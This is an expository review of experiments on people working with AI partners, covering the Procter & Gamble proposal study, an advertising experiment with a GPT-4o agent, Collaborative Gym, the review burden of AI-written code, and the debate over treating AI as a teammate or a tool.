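Experiments with language models have compared whole teams on a much larger scale. Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, studied 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. (An earlier version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* gave the number as 776.)

The company usually develops early product ideas in small groups of commercial staff and research and development (R&D) staff. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair of one commercial and one R&D employee, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Everyone spent a day in an online workshop on a real problem from their own business unit, such as baby care or grooming. Each person or pair came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts scored each proposal from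 1 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced.

| Who wrote the proposal | Proposals | Quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 | 381 |
| Pair without AI | 115 | 0.24 | 412 |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 886 |
| Pair with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 925 |

A gain of 0.37 standard deviations would lift a typical proposal from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it. Giving AI to a pair raised the average by 0.15 standard deviations, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

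The experiment also suggests that a second person added almost nothing to average quality once the first had AI. Two colleagues working separately with AI would have produced two proposals, each about as good as the one they would have written together. There are several reasons for managers to be careful about concluding from this that pairs are a waste of time.

The people with AI also got an hour of training and a list of recommended prompts, so the gain reflects the training as well as the tool. Their proposals were also more than twice as long. The experts may have rewarded the extra detail because it was useful, or partly because long proposals look thorough. The researchers formed the pairs at random for a single day. Colleagues who had worked together for years would have more common ground and might work better together.

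AI seems to have supplied some of the knowledge that people normally get from a colleague. R&D staff working without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff more commercial ones, but the two groups' proposals were about equally technical when they used AI. Among employees who didn't regularly develop products, pairs without AI scored about the same as individuals without it (a difference of 0.02), while individuals with AI scored 0.32 higher.

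People with AI were worse at choosing the best of their five ideas, though. They picked it about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI and 20% for a random choice. The ideas they chose were still better on average, because AI had improved all five.

Participants also felt better when they used AI. Enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose during the task by 0.46 standard deviations more for individuals with AI than for individuals without it. Compared with the same baseline, the rise was 0.64 larger for pairs with AI and 0.27 larger for pairs without it. However, people had signed up partly to learn about AI, so those who used it may just have had a more interesting day. Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured moods after assigning people to their groups, which should account for any initial disappointment but not for boredom later. They also warn that a more pleasant process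 isn't always more creative, because some disagreement in a team leads to better ideas.

### Making advertisements with an AI partner

At Procter & Gamble, the AI was a chatbot that people consulted. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, gave an agent nearly the same powers as a human colleague. In October 2024, they recruited 2,234 people in the United States to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each had 40 minutes to make as many as possible with a partner, who was either another participant or an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had until afterwards.

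The partners shared a chat window and a workspace where both could edit the text, choose a picture or generate a new one. Every ten seconds, the software prompted the agent to do one of these things, send a message or wait. The agent could do everything except submit a finished ad.

People with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads each than people in human pairs. The published figures imply about 5.8 ads per person, compared with 3.8. But human pairs produced more ads per team, about 7.6 compared with 5.8 for a person and an agent.

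It is hard to say how much the agent helped, because nobody in the experiment worked alone. If one person could have made six ads alone, the agent added nothing and the people in human pairs slowed each other down. If that person would have made only four, the agent added nearly two. Ju and Aral acknowledge this gap, but they think the agent partly replaced a human partner, since earlier studies found that people usually produce more with AI than alone.

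The researchers also left out 83 human pairs, 14% of the total, because one partner had dropped out. Excluding them makes the comparison fairer to human pairs, but an employer would still have to deal with partners who leave.

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales. Human-AI teams scored 0.32 points higher than human pairs for their text and 0.14 points lower for their pictures. Raters said they were about equally likely to click on either type of team's ads. The texts by human-AI teams were more alike, which would matter to a company that wants varied ideas.

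Ju and Aral then ran nearly 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared almost five million times. The researchers found no significant overall difference in how often people clicked, how much each click cost or how long people spent reading the report.

They argue that this result hides a real benefit, because ads with better text got more clicks. They estimate that better text raised the click rate of human-AI teams' ads by about 1%, assuming that the text itself, rather than something else about those ads, attracted the clicks. The direct comparison is too imprecise to test this estimate, since it can't rule out a difference of about 5% in either direction.

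### How people talk to an AI partner

The clearest differences were in how people worked. Those with an AI partner sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. Their messages were more often about the task and less often social or emotional. For example, one person told the agent to make a picture of a professional at a desk, while in a human pair one partner apologised for going to get coffee and the other said not to worry.

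They also left more of the writing to their partner, 58% compared with 50% in human pairs. (The average for human pairs has to be 50%, because whatever one partner doesn't write, the other does.)

Of the people with an AI partner, 94.5% thought afterwards that it might be or probably was an AI, although nobody had told them. Only 57.4% of those with a human partner were fairly sure they had been working with a person. This suspicion could cause problems for collectives, since people who doubt that their partner is human may put less effort into getting to know them.

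In human pairs, people who sent a larger share of social messages tended to produce more ads. With an AI partner, that advantage disappeared, and a larger share of social messages was associated with lower ratings. Ju and Aral conclude that people get more and better work out of an AI partner when they focus on the task.

Ju and Aral's figures support a weaker conclusion about the amount of work. With an AI partner, someone who wrote only about the task would be expected to produce just half an ad more than someone who never mentioned it. The link with quality is stronger, but the researchers didn't assign people how to communicate, so those who were good at the job or used to working with AI may have written more direct messages anyway. Ju and Aral accept that this part of their analysis can't establish cause and effect.

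### When a partner is harder to replace

Both experiments used tasks that one person could finish alone. Coactive design calls this a soft dependency, meaning that a partner's help is useful but not required. This makes it easier for AI to replace a colleague. A rescue in which one person must steady a beam while another pulls someone out has a hard dependency, which a chatbot can't meet however good its advice is.

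Replacing a person with an automated agent can also damage coordination. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory study in which teams played a cooperative Super Mario game and an automated player replaced one of the people. The automated player was better at the game than the people, but team performance fell because people trusted each other less and coordinated badly. How much the others have to adjust to a new member may matter more than how skilled it is.

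*Collaborative Gym* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents do better working with their users than alone. People and agents plan a trip, analyse a table of data or write a review of related research in a shared workspace. They don't have to take turns, so an agent must decide when to act, ask or wait, much as LookOut did.

Users preferred the collaborative agents' results to those of fully autonomous agents in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for research reviews. These figures exclude collaborations in which the agent delivered no result. People may prefer a travel plan because they helped make it, but the users also knew what they wanted from the trip, which an autonomous agent would have had to guess. Shao and colleagues also found that the collaborative agents had trouble communicating and keeping track of the situation.

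All these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. Newer models may have closed the gap in picture quality, for example, but it is less clear that they would remove the need to find out what a user wants.

### Who checks the work?

In the advertising experiment, people could submit an ad as soon as they were happy with it. In most organisations, a colleague would have to check it first. Software teams offer the best evidence on how much work this checking adds because they record both the proposal and the review. A developer proposes changes in a pull request, and a colleague reviews them before they become part of the shared program.

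In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues studied 802 developers and estimated their pull request output at 2.09 times the baseline. This might be a problem for reviewers. Suppose a team used to produce 20 pull requests a week and could review 25. At 2.09 times its old output, it would produce about 42, so the backlog would grow by 17 a week. After a month, a new request would wait nearly three weeks for review.

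*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in industry reports. In one of these, the software analytics company Faros AI covered more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams and found that AI use was associated with 21% more completed tasks and 98% more merged pull requests, but also with 91% more review time and 9% more defects per developer.

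Longer reviews can cancel most of the time an agent saves. Suppose a change takes six hours to write and two to review. If an agent halves the writing time, the total falls from eight hours to five. But if review also takes 91% longer, the total is about 6.8 hours, so the team saves about 1.2 hours instead of three. Even if the agent wrote the code instantly and review still took two hours, the team would work only four times as fast.

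These figures are less alarming than they first appear. The teams in the Faros report merged almost twice as many pull requests, so the extra work still got through review. If the figures for defects and pull requests cover the same developers, defects per pull request fell by about 45%, though the requests may also have been smaller. The report also shows only an association, since teams that adopted AI early may have differed from the others in many ways.

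Other evidence is mixed. According to Díaz and colleagues, Google's DORA research programme found in 2024 that teams that used more AI delivered software more slowly and less reliably. A year later, it linked AI to faster but still less reliable delivery. In a randomised trial by METR with tools from early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial is now dated as a measure of what AI can do, but it is still a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work.

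Review is also hard to manage because one person gets the credit for new code and another has to check it. A developer who sends out five pull requests a day looks productive, even if colleagues spend their afternoons reading them. Incentive engineering is meant to address this kind of problem. A team could count completed reviews as part of each person's output, or limit how many requests a developer can have waiting at once.

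Reviewing an agent's code can also take more thought than reviewing a colleague's. A colleague can explain their choices, but an agent's reasons may be in a chat that nobody kept, so the reviewer has to work out the intention from the code. Díaz and colleagues cite research in which most pull requests written by agents waited a long time for review or were never reviewed.

Díaz and colleagues propose that people first write a detailed specification of what the software should do. The agent works from it, and the reviewer checks the result against it. This gives the reviewer and the agent some of the common ground that colleagues build by talking, but writing and checking the specification also takes time. They based the proposal mostly on practitioners' reports and say it still needs testing.

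Teams could have a second AI system do the reviewing, which would be faster, but the two models may share blind spots. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet and Gemini tended to fail on the same questions. A sensible compromise would be to let software check routine changes and have people review those that would be hard to undo.

### The case for teammates

Research on human-autonomy teaming treats software as a member of the team rather than a tool. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes turning autonomous systems into teammates as one of the field's main challenges. These systems would detect when a person is struggling and adapt to help.

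*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 studies of people working with agents and sets out the usual argument for such teams. Agents are good at fast calculation and at finding patterns in large amounts of data. People understand context, make ethical judgements and cope better with unfamiliar situations. In fields such as medicine and aviation, people also have to keep the final say. To combine these strengths, people and agents need shared goals, a division of responsibilities and continuing coordination.

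This is a good argument for cooperation, but it doesn't yet show that the machine should be a teammate. A calculator also complements its user, who doesn't need to negotiate with it. The argument is stronger for agents that act on their own for long periods, because a person can't correct an agent's plans without knowing them.

The National Academies' review of human-AI teaming argues that thinking of people and AI as a team encourages designers to consider how each depends on the other, instead of perfecting the software and leaving the operator to adapt. It also holds that, for ethical and practical reasons, people should remain in charge rather than be equal partners with the AI.

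### The case against, and the replies

In their 2007 article *Can Robots Be Teammates?*, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that successful human teams depend on qualities that robots lack, such as humanlike mental models and a sense of self. People might therefore find robots untrustworthy and reject them as team members. Groom and Nass recommended designing robots to complement people rather than take over a human role.

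The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that the teammate metaphor leads designers to imitate people and neglect what computers do best. A spreadsheet, for example, would not be more useful if it behaved like an accountant. He also worries that calling a machine a teammate obscures who is responsible when it fails. He prefers to think of AI as a powerful tool or appliance that people control, and points out that even a highly automated system can leave people with a lot of control.

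In *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, Cila (2022) takes a middle position. She starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of two people acting together, such as flatmates cleaning a living room. Each is committed to the shared job, responds to what the other does and is willing to help. Their plans also have to fit together. If one flatmate insists on ecological cleaning products and the other secretly uses something else, they aren't really cooperating, even if the room ends up clean.

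Cila thinks agents need basic versions of these abilities, but that working with an agent should feel different from working with a person. An agent doesn't need a personality to respond when its partner changes the plan. This answers much of Shneiderman's first objection, because it separates useful coordination from the imitation of people.

Bratman's account also helps explain the trouble with code review. He describes people who agree on a plan and then do their parts separately, without responding to each other along the way. He calls this "prepackaged cooperation" and doesn't count it as full cooperation. A developer who gives an agent a task and returns hours later to a finished pull request has much the same arrangement. Any misunderstanding then lasts until the review, when correcting it takes the most work.

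Bratman's account also fits human-agent collectives less well because he deliberately left out groups with a structure of authority, such as an orchestra that follows a conductor. Nearly everyone who works with an agent can give it orders or switch it off, and a disaster response has commanders. A theory of cooperation between equals can help identify useful abilities, but it can't determine who should make the final decision.

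It also doesn't settle who is responsible. Shneiderman's concern applies whenever people can blame a machine for a decision that somebody chose to give it. Supporters of teaming can reply that a team may include members who don't answer for its results, and that the National Academies' approach keeps people in charge. But a reviewer with a three-week backlog may have no real control over the decisions.

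### What the experiments add to the dispute

The main result of the Procter & Gamble experiment in *The Cybernetic Teammate* fits the tool view as well as the teammate view suggested by the title. A person with a good tool can do the work of two people, and the participants used a chatbot that answered when prompted. Their improved moods are some evidence against Groom and Nass's prediction that people would reject machines, but a pleasant one-day workshop is a weak test of whether people would trust a machine in an emergency.

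Ju and Aral's experiment bears more directly on the dispute, because the agent could do nearly everything a human partner could. People still gave it more instructions, did less of the editing and made less effort to be friendly. They seem to have treated it more like a capable assistant than a peer. This supports Shneiderman's view and suggests designers would gain little from making such an agent good at small talk.

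But people also sent the agent more messages, so they evidently had a lot to coordinate. *Collaborative Gym* also found that agents that worked with their users generally produced better results than those that worked alone. Whether or not agents are considered teammates, both studies support building them to ask questions, explain and change course.

None of these experiments tested the effect of calling an agent a teammate or a tool. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same agent, telling half that it is a teammate and half that it is a tool, and comparing how well the two groups work and how often they catch the agent's mistakes. Ju and Aral suggest two related experiments: telling only some people that their partner is an AI, and varying how capable the agent is without changing the type of partner.

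Such a study would ideally last for months. Wang and colleagues found that most research covers how people and agents divide tasks and coordinate, and far less covers how teams form or improve over time. A person might treat an agent as a tool on the first day and depend on it like a colleague by the hundredth. A 40-minute experiment can't show when that change happens or whether it makes the person less careful.
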